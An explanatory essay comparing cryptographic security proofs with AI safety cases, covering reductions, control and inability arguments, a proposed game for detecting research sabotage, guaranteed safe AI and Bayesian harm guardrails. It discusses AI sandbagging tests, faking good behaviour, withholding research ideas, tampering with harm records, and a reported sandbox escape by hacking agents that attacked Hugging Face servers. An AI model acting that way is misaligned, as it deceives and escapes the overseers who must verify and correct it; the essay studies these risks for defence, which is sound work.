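# Stating AI safety guarantees as reductions to explicit minimal assumptions

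## Security proofs in cryptography and safety cases for AI

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and intact when someone is trying to read or tamper with it. Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a system is secure. They usually prove a conditional result, that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a named problem that researchers believe is hard. The procedure that turns a successful attack into a solution to that problem is called a reduction, and the whole argument is called a security proof.

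Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Some leading AI developers have now made safety cases part of their safety policies. Safety cases and security proofs developed separately, and several researchers think that people writing safety cases for AI can learn from security proofs.

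### One security proof from start to finish

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message, written as a string of bits (zeros and ones), over a line that other people can read. If they already share a secret random string of the same length, Alice can encrypt the message by combining it with the secret string using XOR (written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Bob recovers the message by XORing the encrypted message, called the ciphertext, with the same secret string. Each bit of the secret string is a fair coin flip, so each bit of the ciphertext is too, whatever Alice wrote, and even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message's contents.

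Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, which is impractical when messages can run to several gigabytes (IIT Hyderabad lecture notes, *Computational Security, Pseudorandom Generators, Stream Ciphers*). Cryptographers therefore settle for weaker secrecy and use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed algorithm G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Alice and Bob share only the seed k. Alice sends c = m ⊕ G(k), and Bob computes c ⊕ G(k) to recover the message m.

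Shannon's result rules out perfect secrecy for this scheme. To ask whether it is secure in some weaker and still useful sense, cryptographers first have to fix what would count as breaking it. They do this with a security game, a precise experiment between a referee and an adversary, where the adversary is any algorithm at all within stated limits of time and access. The version in Paderborn University's *Pseudorandom generators & encryption* goes like this:

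1. The referee picks a random key k.
2. The adversary A picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee flips a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1, encrypts m_b, and gives A the ciphertext.
4. A outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

This setup deliberately favors the adversary, which chooses both messages and only has to say which one was encrypted. If no efficient algorithm can do even this, then none can work out any single bit of a random message from its ciphertext.

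An adversary can win half the time by guessing blindly, so one that wins with probability 1/2 + ε is said to have advantage ε. The scheme counts as secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n, and "negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c. The definition of "negligible" is this strict because an attacker can make up for a chance of success that shrinks only polynomially by repeating the attack. For example, an attacker who guesses a secret correctly one time in a thousand needs only about three thousand independent tries to be right at least once with probability above 0.9.

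The generator needs a definition too. A distinguisher is an algorithm D that receives a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the generator's strings and how often it does so on truly random ones:

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1] |

Here s is a random seed and r is a random string as long as the generator's output. G is a pseudorandom generator if this difference is negligible for every efficient D.

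University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives a small example of a failure. A program produces eight-bit strings that are random except that the second bit is always 0. A distinguisher that checks the second bit accepts all of these strings and half of all random strings, so its advantage is 1/2. With twenty strings instead of one, the advantage rises to about 0.999999.

The definition needs the word "efficient". A generator with a three-bit seed and a four-bit output can produce at most eight of the sixteen possible outputs, so a distinguisher that lists them all and checks whether its string is on the list has an advantage of at least 1/2. The same method works in principle against every generator, but for a 1,024-bit seed the list has 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, which is too many to write out.

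Now for the reduction. Suppose somebody has an efficient adversary A that wins the encryption game with probability 1/2 + ε. Nobody needs to know how A works. The following distinguisher D runs A as a subroutine. Given a string w, which is either an output of G or truly random, D does this:

1. Run A until it produces its two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. Flip a fair coin b and compute c = w ⊕ m_b.
3. Give c to A and wait for its guess b′.
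4. Output 1 if b′ = b, and 0 otherwise.

There are two cases. If w came from the generator, then c is exactly the ciphertext that the real scheme would have produced, and A is playing the real game. It guesses right with probability 1/2 + ε, so D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. If w is truly random, then c is a string of fair coin flips that carries no trace of b. No algorithm can do better than chance on it, however clever, so D outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The difference is

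(1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε.

D has advantage ε against the generator G. It is also about as fast as A, since it adds only a coin flip and an XOR. So if ε is not negligible, G is not a pseudorandom generator.

We can check the reduction on the faulty strings from Ottawa. Suppose Alice used them in place of G(k). An adversary could submit a message of all zeros and a message of all ones, look at the second bit of the ciphertext, and win every time, so ε equals 1/2. The reduction turns this adversary into a distinguisher that outputs 1 on every faulty string and on half of the random ones. Its advantage is 1/2, the same as that of the distinguisher that looked at the second bit directly, even though the reduction does not specify where the flaw is.

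Some textbooks have ε/2 where the calculation above has ε. IIT Hyderabad scores the distinguisher by a coin flip. A referee decides at random which kind of string to hand over, and the distinguisher has to name the kind. It is then right with probability 1/2 · (1/2 + ε) + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2 + ε/2. The algorithm and the gap between its two rates are the same, and only the scale differs. If both contests are measured as an excess over one half, the reduction loses a factor of two. That loss is unimportant, but other reductions lose far more.

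### What the proof establishes

The theorem is that if G is a pseudorandom generator, then the scheme is secure against an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext. The "if" clause is the assumption, which the guarantee relies on but does not prove. Nobody has proved that G, or any other algorithm, is a pseudorandom generator. Pseudorandom generators cannot exist if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and whether that is true (the P versus NP question) is still open. A proof that they exist would therefore settle some of the oldest open questions in the theory of computing, as course notes from UT Austin explain. The notes also describe the fast generators in everyday use as rather ad hoc and trusted on heuristic grounds.

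The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the game. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts. The two copies of G(k) cancel, leaving the XOR of the two messages, which may reveal a great deal. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the adversary in the game saw only one ciphertext.

The University of Ottawa lecture considers the objection that all this work has only replaced one unsolved problem with another. It reasonably answers that looking random is a well-defined property that people can test for, by checking the bias of single bits, then correlations between bits, and then many other statistical properties. A generator is also much simpler to study than an encryption scheme in use, with its messages and its users. One good generator can support many schemes, so many people have reason to attack it, and a failure would not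 stay hidden in one product.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) call this the "win-win paradigm" in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course at MIT. Either the system is secure, or someone has broken the assumption and so learned something new about a hard problem.

In the early days of modern cryptography, designers defended their algorithms with heuristic arguments, and people considered an algorithm secure until someone found an attack (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*). Michael Rabin showed in 1979 that breaking one system was as hard as factoring large numbers. But the full pattern of definition, assumption and reduction dates from 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption as encryption that gives an efficient adversary no partial information about the message. They built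 a scheme and proved that any adversary that broke it could be used to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo a product of two large primes, which nobody knew how to do efficiently without knowing the primes. Manuel Blum, Micali and Andrew Yao developed the theory of pseudorandom generators in the same years.

### Safety cases

Safety cases are older than security proofs in cryptography. Britain formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A developer must make a positive argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, and someone else then assesses the argument.

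Safety engineers usually sort the contents of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For an AI model that a company plans to offer to the public, the top claim might be that the model will not enable a serious cyberattack. A narrower claim supporting it might be that the model cannot carry out certain difficult steps of such an attack. The evidence would be test results in which the model failed at those steps. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, including why these steps were tested and not others, and why failing the tests means that the model really lacks the ability. People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published safety case for AI that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the two.

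A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or might not follow from its support. Safety engineers took the word from epistemology. Evidence that the model helped someone break into a bank would be a defeater of the first kind. A sign that the model had failed the tests on purpose would be a defeater of the second kind, because the test results would still be accurate but would no longer be good evidence of what the model can do. Writing a good safety case largely means finding defeaters and answering them.

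Much of the work on AI safety cases builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). *Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting, meaning that the estimated probability over the deployment period is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will run, then lists concrete unacceptable outcomes (such as the model's weights leaving the company's server) and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then assesses the parts of the system, and finally the ways the parts could combine to cause harm.

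They distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could make.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, thinks of ways to cause the harm and designs simpler proxy tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do. The developer then trains the model specifically on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails at them. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as everyone who will later use the model.

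In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model might be capable of the harm but argues that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it. Clymer and colleagues want this argument to assume that some of the models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Cryptographers make a similar assumption about adversaries. But the control argument relies on a red team's attempt to list the strategies, while the proof about Alice's encryption covers every efficient strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

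A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of conditions. The difficulty is inferring how the system will behave in use from how it behaved in testing. Conditions may change after release, or the model may react catastrophically to an input too rare to have appeared in testing. Worse, the model might fake good behavior while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave.

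The fourth kind is the deference argument, in which AI advisers that have already earned trust vouch for other systems. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds in roughly this order as AI grows more capable. They rated sixteen specific arguments on how practical each is, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three criteria.

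Safety cases are also known to fail when the argument omits something important and the assessors don't notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a concern of this kind after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, to be read beside the developer's case for it. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Their own objection is that AI safety cases start too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that a developer who only tests the finished product and finds nothing wrong has left out most of the work needed to make it safe.

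### Could a safety case take the form of a reduction?

Comparing security proofs with safety cases raises the question of whether the developer of an AI system could show that if the system causes the harm, then one of these named statements is false.

If a set of premises implies that a system is safe, then an accident means that at least one premise was false. Any inability argument can therefore be trivially rewritten as a reduction: if the model enables a catastrophe, then the red team missed a strategy, the training failed to bring out the model's abilities, or something else on the list went wrong. This is mildly useful because it forces the developer to write the list down. But the encryption proof gives more. It proves that its premise implies its conclusion, so there is no gap for an assessor to overlook. The reduction also turns an attack into a working distinguisher, which anyone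 can run to see that the assumption has failed. And the assumption is about something much simpler than the system that depends on it, whereas "the red team was good enough" is hardly easier to judge than "the model is safe".

A few people have argued for trying to give AI safety cases some or all of these further properties. The most developed attempts concern debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

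*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an early argument for borrowing from computer security. A security expert in the dialogue explains that a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that the story should need as few assumptions as possible. Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily careful programmer hides the file, and perhaps encrypts it and hides the key as well. A better programmer stores only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check but not reverse, so the story no longer needs the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky wanted the same for AI. He thought developers should build a system to stop and wait for approval once it has improved by more than a set amount, so that its safety doesn't depend on a guess about how fast it could improve itself overnight.

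The dialogue also gives a good reason to think about adversaries at all. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. On Yudkowsky's account, the difference is that the attacker is searching for bad inputs. A capable AI system may itself do a great deal of searching, so random testing is less reassuring than it seems.

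Four decades after her work with Micali, Goldwasser explicitly proposes applying cryptography's approach to machine learning. She and Vinod Vaikuntanathan want researchers to define a machine-learning task, model the adversary, define what a trustworthy solution would be, and then prove that a given solution is trustworthy if an assumption holds. The assumption could be that a mathematical problem is hard, that not all of the parties collude, or that a piece of hardware works as promised. *A perspective on AI safety*, a short online post, suggests using regularities that researchers have observed in large models, such as the way performance improves with scale, as explicit assumptions. Red teams would then attack the assumptions directly, and when a defence failed, its designers could tell whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in their assumptions about how models behave.

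None of them thinks the method will carry over unchanged. In *Cryptography and AI*, a talk to fellow cryptographers, Vaikuntanathan described cryptography as "theory first" and adversarial, and AI as empirical and optimistic. After describing a series of attacks that get harmful requests past the filters around AI models, he conceded that there was still no definition of alignment for a defence to meet. Villa and colleagues ran into the same problem when they wrote a security game for AI systems. The game's referee needs a rule for deciding whether an answer was helpful and harmless. They assume such a rule exists, because in their view no algorithm can define what is correct or useful in a general-purpose system. For example, a system asked "what is my next meeting?" could correctly but unhelpfully answer that it is the one after the current meeting.

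## Defining what counts as a failure

The referee in the encryption game flipped the coin itself, so it can tell whether the adversary won by comparing two bits. The reduction depends on this check, because the distinguisher D could not choose its output without knowing whether the guess was right. A reduction for an AI system has to start with an equally exact definition of failure. Cryptographers needed several attempts to find theirs, even for something as narrow as encryption.

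### How attacks changed the definition of secure encryption

Alice's scheme is secure against an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext, but it breaks if she uses her key twice. Cryptographers deal with this by giving the adversary more access. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary can ask the referee to encrypt any messages it likes under the same key, both before and after it names m₀ and m₁. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext fails, because the adversary can ask for an encryption of m₀ and compare it with the ciphertext it must identify. Alice can repair her scheme by picking a fresh random number for each message, sending it openly, and using it with her key to compute a new string for the XOR.

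The repaired scheme still fails against an attacker who can send ciphertexts to Bob and watch what he does with them. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the referee decrypts anything the adversary submits except the ciphertext whose message the adversary has to identify. The adversary can flip the first bit of the message part of that ciphertext, submit the result, and get back m_b with its first bit flipped, so it wins every time.

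Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined a version of this attack in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon defined a stronger one in 1991. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were doing something close to decrypting messages for strangers. Many engineers had considered the attack a theoretical concern because they thought no sensible system would do that.

The servers used RSA, in which the ciphertext of a number m is c = mᵉ mod N, where e and N are public. The standard of the time required every message to begin with two fixed bytes before encryption, and many servers sent back an error if a decrypted message did not. An attacker who had recorded c could choose a number s and send the server c·sᵉ mod N, which decrypts to m·s mod N. The server did not reveal this number, but if it sent back no error, the attacker knew that the number began with the two fixed bytes and so lay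 in a narrow range, which ruled out most of the remaining candidates for m. About a million such messages were enough to recover m, and with it the key to a web session.

Bleichenbacher used one bit of information that the servers gave away and that nobody had counted as access. He did not factor N or find any weakness in RSA as a mathematical problem. Cryptographers now normally require public-key encryption to withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks. Under this definition, the adversary gets complete decryptions, which is far more than any server would give, so the definition also covers small leaks that nobody has thought to list. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the modern form, in which the adversary is a randomized computation with access to oracles, subroutines that answer its queries. The choice of oracles is part of the definition, and attackers have broken protocols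 that had valid proofs by using access that the definition left out.

### A game for research sabotage

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, M, run experiments on the company's next generation of models, and wants to claim that M does not sabotage the work. A first attempt at a game could go like this:

1. The referee picks a research task x, such as testing whether a new training method makes models more honest, and gives M the code and data.
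2. M works on the task and returns a result y.
3. M wins if y is sabotaged.

The first two steps are fine, but the third only repeats the word that the game was supposed to define. The rule "M wins if y is wrong" would count honest mistakes as sabotage and miss an agent that quietly drops its most promising idea and reports something true but useless. The rule "M wins if it meant to do harm" depends on the model's motive, which nobody can reliably determine.

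A better attempt compares the result with what M could have done. Let V(x, y) be the quality of result y on task x, and let V*(x) be the highest quality that M is able to reach on that task. M sabotages x if

V(x, y) < V*(x) − Δ,

where Δ is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. This definition doesn't mention motives, and it covers both the false result and the withheld idea.

The referee cannot compute either quantity. To learn V*(x), the company would have to train M to do its best and then assume that the training had worked, which is the same assumption that inability arguments rely on. To learn V(x, y), somebody would have to judge research that the company may have given to M because its own staff could not do it.

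The referee could use tasks whose answers it already knows. It could hide a bug in the code and see whether M reports it, which is easy to check. If M sabotages 1% of tasks, 300 such tests would all come out clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean results are decent evidence against a 1% sabotage rate. But an agent that does 10,000 tasks a year and sabotages only the ten that matter most has a rate of 0.1%, and it would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time. Both probabilities assume that M cannot tell a planted task from a real one. If it can, the tests could all come out clean however often it sabotages real tasks.

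The definition could instead refer to a fact that the referee cannot check. Cryptographers sometimes do this too. In the security game for a proof system, the adversary wins by getting a false statement accepted, even if nobody can quickly tell that it is false. Researchers who work on debate do something similar when they define honesty by an error rate, the fraction of questions that a system answers wrongly. Such a definition can be exact, but M might win without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

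The game must also define which inputs count, and an incident in July 2026 shows that a developer can get this wrong. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were doing hacking exercises in an isolated test environment. They escaped through the package registry, the only part of the environment that could reach the internet. Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its production servers. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that those tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. For a research agent, x would have to include every file and web page that M reads, messages from other copies of M, and any clue about whether the task is a test.

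### Every adversary, or one system

A typical security theorem, in Barthe's wording, begins "for every adversary" and states that there is a solver for the hard problem whose success is tied to the adversary's. The company's claim is only about the agent its training run happened to produce.

If the company could prove that no efficient agent could sabotage research under its monitoring, the proof would cover M and nobody would need to study M. A control argument aims at something like this. For open-ended research, I think the universal claim is probably false, because some possible agent knows more than the company's reviewers and can hide a flaw they won't find. The existence of such an agent would refute a cryptographic theorem, but it matters to the company only if M is such an agent. The company can therefore rely on a weaker claim about M, but to support that claim it has to assume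 facts about M or the training that produced M.

The weaker claim still requires M to behave on every input, and Kang and Kim build their analysis on this requirement. They suppose that a program can check whether a system P, run on input x for s steps, has violated a rule such as "never leave the sandbox". An attacker can show that P is unsafe with one pair x and s for which the check finds a violation. Logicians call the claim that such a pair exists a Σ₁ statement. A defender has to show that no such pair exists, which is a Π₁ statement, and passed tests can establish this only if they cover every pair.

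They also prove that better red teams don't remove the problem. Under mild conditions, for any computable method of choosing test inputs and any computable rule for when to stop, there are infinitely many unsafe programs in which the method will find no violation. Checking every state of a real computer is impractical, though possible in principle because its memory is finite, since n bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states and n is in the billions.

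We can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every possible step, and rules out a violation. Sabotage is harder to analyze than escape because the analysis begins with a check that a program can run on a finite record, and withholding an idea, unlike escaping, leaves no such record.

### Guaranteed safe AI

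David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of powerful AI should give proofs about its effects on the world. Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a proof certificate that other people can check.

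For an AI that manages an electrical grid, the world model would contain the equations for the current in each line and a range for the demand in each town. The specification might require that no line carry more than its rated load for longer than a minute. The AI proposes a switching plan, and the verifier approves the plan only if it can prove that the lines stay within their limits for every level of demand in the range.

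*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes certificates of different strengths. The strongest kind shows that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. A weaker kind proves a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component overheats. A still weaker kind proves that a calculation would converge to a correct bound if it ran for long enough, but not how far off the current estimate is.

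This is closer to the encryption proof than an ordinary safety case is, since a machine has checked that the premises imply the conclusion. If the grid fails anyway, then something in a short list was false. Kang and Kim set out the list for any proof of safety:

- The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory in which the proof takes place is consistent.
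- The definitions are adequate, so that the formal specification means what people mean by safety.
- The deployed system can do nothing that the model of it cannot do.

The proof establishes none of these conditions. Verifiers do have bugs. For example, an OpenAI agent recently used a flaw in Lean, a widely used proof checker, to prove a contradiction in two separate ways. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Still, these two conditions are fairly safe to assume, because every proof in the same system relies on them and many people have reason to look for faults. Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly dispute the other two conditions.

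Critics object that nobody can write down what counts as harm. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich has argued that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect account of what the system doesn't know. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a specification can be much narrower than human values. It can list the states a particular system must not enter and leave performance to a separate requirement. The black-box simplex design needs even less specification. It pairs the advanced AI with a simple backup controller, and the verifier only has to show that the next couple of steps leave the system in a state the backup can recover from.

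I find the reply convincing for grids and supply chains. Its author concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. A research agent's work is about as open as a chatbot's. One of the post's other ideas does help with sabotage, but only when a question has a provably unique answer, which is rare in research. If the verifier demands a proof that an answer is the only correct one, a malicious AI can only supply that answer or decline, so it can't hide anything in its choice of wording.

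The complaint about world models is that a guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that they are accurate. Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in the post, says that any guarantee will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose software engineers had verified would run as designed, although nobody had proved anything about the physical process of landing on Mars.

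The post accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly keep a temperature's predicted range below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The proof needs a sound overapproximation, a model whose range of possible outcomes always includes what really happens. In the post's virus example, predicting how many times a patient will cough is hopeless, but one might guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by modelling each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and showing that none lets the virus in. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of overapproximation.

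In this example, somebody still has to establish that the model of the membrane never misses a real route into the cell, which is a claim about biology that no verifier can check. Small errors in the model also add up. If its probabilities are off by at most δ at each step, the total error over T steps can be as much as Tδ, so a proved bound of p on the chance of harm supports a bound of only p + Tδ in reality. If δ is one in a thousand, that bound is at least 1 after a thousand steps, so the proof no longer limits the real chance of harm.

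Recent work on world models supports this. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes from a survey of 163 works that accurate prediction alone is not enough to show safety, because errors in a model's observations, memory or dynamics can each lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a more hopeful view. It argues that agents should learn models that people can analyze formally, and points to methods that already measure the error such a model introduces. Measuring δ would at least quantify the assumption.

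*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a different problem. The verifier checks a fixed policy and a fixed model, but an agent that keeps learning from a mistaken model may settle into stable bad behavior that the original check did not cover. Proponents would answer with a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a safer system when the two diverge. This works if the divergence appears before the damage occurs.

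Lastly, the defenders reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they write theirs down. That's true, and it is a real advantage. But a world model of the grid supports only guarantees about the grid, so fewer people have reason to test it than to test a pseudorandom generator, which many systems share.

### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

Yoshua Bengio, one of the proposal's co-authors, has worked with Cohen and colleagues on what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. Their 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compares the situation to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote might overrule that member. If the committee instead relies on whichever member predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may never act. The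 paper proposes considering only the members whose theories are still plausible, and relying on the one who predicts the most harm.

Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After data D, its posterior probability P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) times the probability of the data under τ. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior of the true theory τ* tends to 1. After enough data, though the theorem does not specify how much, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm always predicts at least as much harm as there really is.

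An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are not independent. The paper has a second argument for this case:

1. On average, the quantity 1/P(τ* | D) does not increase as data arrive.
2. A positive quantity that doesn't increase on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* never falls below δ·P(τ*).
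4. Choose a number α smaller than δ·P(τ*). Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. That combined posterior is at most 1, so τ* is always among the theories kept.
5. The highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts is therefore at least the true probability.

A guardrail can block every action for which that highest probability exceeds a threshold C. The only assumptions are that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that somebody can calculate the posteriors.

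Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the arms' payouts depend on their visible features. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned very little. With α close to 1, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values of α in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, which has no guarantee.

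The threshold, C, also needs to be chosen carefully. Many agents still died when C was 0.1, even with a guardrail that used the true theory, because a run of 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, ends in disaster 93% of the time.

The paper also faces a problem from the sabotage game, where the referee cannot see what happened. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. The two agree on all the data until somebody tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot favor the right one. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful. I think this is the paper's best idea for defining sabotage, but it only helps if somebody has included such a theory on the list.

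In practice a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to limit the guardrail's excessive caution and how to translate ordinary-language descriptions of harm into events that can be given probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team that includes Bengio, addresses the related worry that the predictor might develop goals of its own. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone acts on a prediction, and the paper argues formally that such a system can predict agents without being one. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens if people build the predictor into an agent.

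### The programmes in 2026

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in places like power grids. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

Most of that plan has changed. Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, but ARIA now says on its *Safeguarded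 AI* page that this hypothesis has been falsified.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple advises. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million meant for machine learning will now go to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and the first application will be cybersecurity. The programme ends in 2027. Software is a sensible place to start, because a program can be modelled much more accurately than a city's electricity demand. Ammann also accepts the critics' main point, writing that as AI takes over the work of proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the money goes to helping people inspect those specs and assumptions.

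Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It was still building its honest predictor in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

The group closest to cryptography is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers. It wants precise definitions of safety, mechanisms that provably meet them, and proofs of what is impossible. RESI doesn't expect to finish the definitions first, since developing a new protocol may lead to the right concept. Chosen-ciphertext security developed over years in much the same way. Rackoff and Simon published their definition in 1991, and Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published the first practical scheme that provably met it under a standard assumption in 1998, the year of Bleichenbacher's attack.

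## What makes an assumption explicit, minimal and testable

Cryptographers call an assumption standard when many of them have studied it and many schemes rely on it. The assumption behind Cramer and Shoup's scheme was standard in this sense. But anyone can invent a new assumption and prove something from it, so cryptographers also need ways to judge assumptions that are not yet standard.

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) begins with a story about a bad assumption. Alice tells her colleague Bob that she has designed a new signature scheme, which marks messages so that anyone can check who sent them. She has invented a function that only the holder of a secret can run backwards, and a hash function, which turns any message into a short string. To sign a message, she hashes it and runs the result backwards through the first function. Her proof that the scheme is secure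 assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. But that is the definition of a secure signature scheme, so the proof gives Bob no new reason to trust the scheme.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Assumption A is weaker than assumption B if B implies A. Cryptographers prefer to rely on A, because it is true whenever B is and may still be true if B is false.

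Three of Naor's examples form a ladder. In each of them, N is the product of two large random primes.

- **Factoring:** no efficient algorithm can find the two primes.
- **RSA:** given N, an exponent e and a random number s, no efficient algorithm can find a number a with aᵉ = s mod N.
- **Difference RSA:** given a number D, no efficient algorithm can find x and y with xᵉ − yᵉ = D mod N, even after seeing many other such pairs in which it chose x.

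Anyone who can factor N can also compute e-th roots modulo N, so the RSA assumption implies the factoring assumption. Anyone who can compute e-th roots can pick any x and take the e-th root of xᵉ − D to get a y with xᵉ − yᵉ = D, so the difference RSA assumption implies the RSA assumption. The factoring assumption is therefore the weakest of the three.

The assumption that one-way functions exist is even weaker than the assumption that factoring is hard. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical output. If factoring is hard, then multiplying two primes is a one-way function.

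The existence of one-way functions is close to the weakest useful assumption. Suppose a generator G stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits, and an efficient algorithm finds seeds from outputs. A distinguisher can run this algorithm on a string w and check whether the seed it returns produces w. The check often succeeds if w came from G. If w is random, it succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, because only 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings have a seed. So a pseudorandom generator of this kind is always a one-way function. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved the harder converse, that one can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

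Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* explains that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for much of modern cryptography. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* describes this as a general programme of finding the assumption that is both necessary and sufficient for a task, then designing a system that is secure if and only if that assumption holds. For example, secure digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. Agreeing on a secret key with a stranger over a public line seems to need a stronger assumption. A proof that this is possible using only a one-way permutation as a black box would also prove that P ≠ NP.

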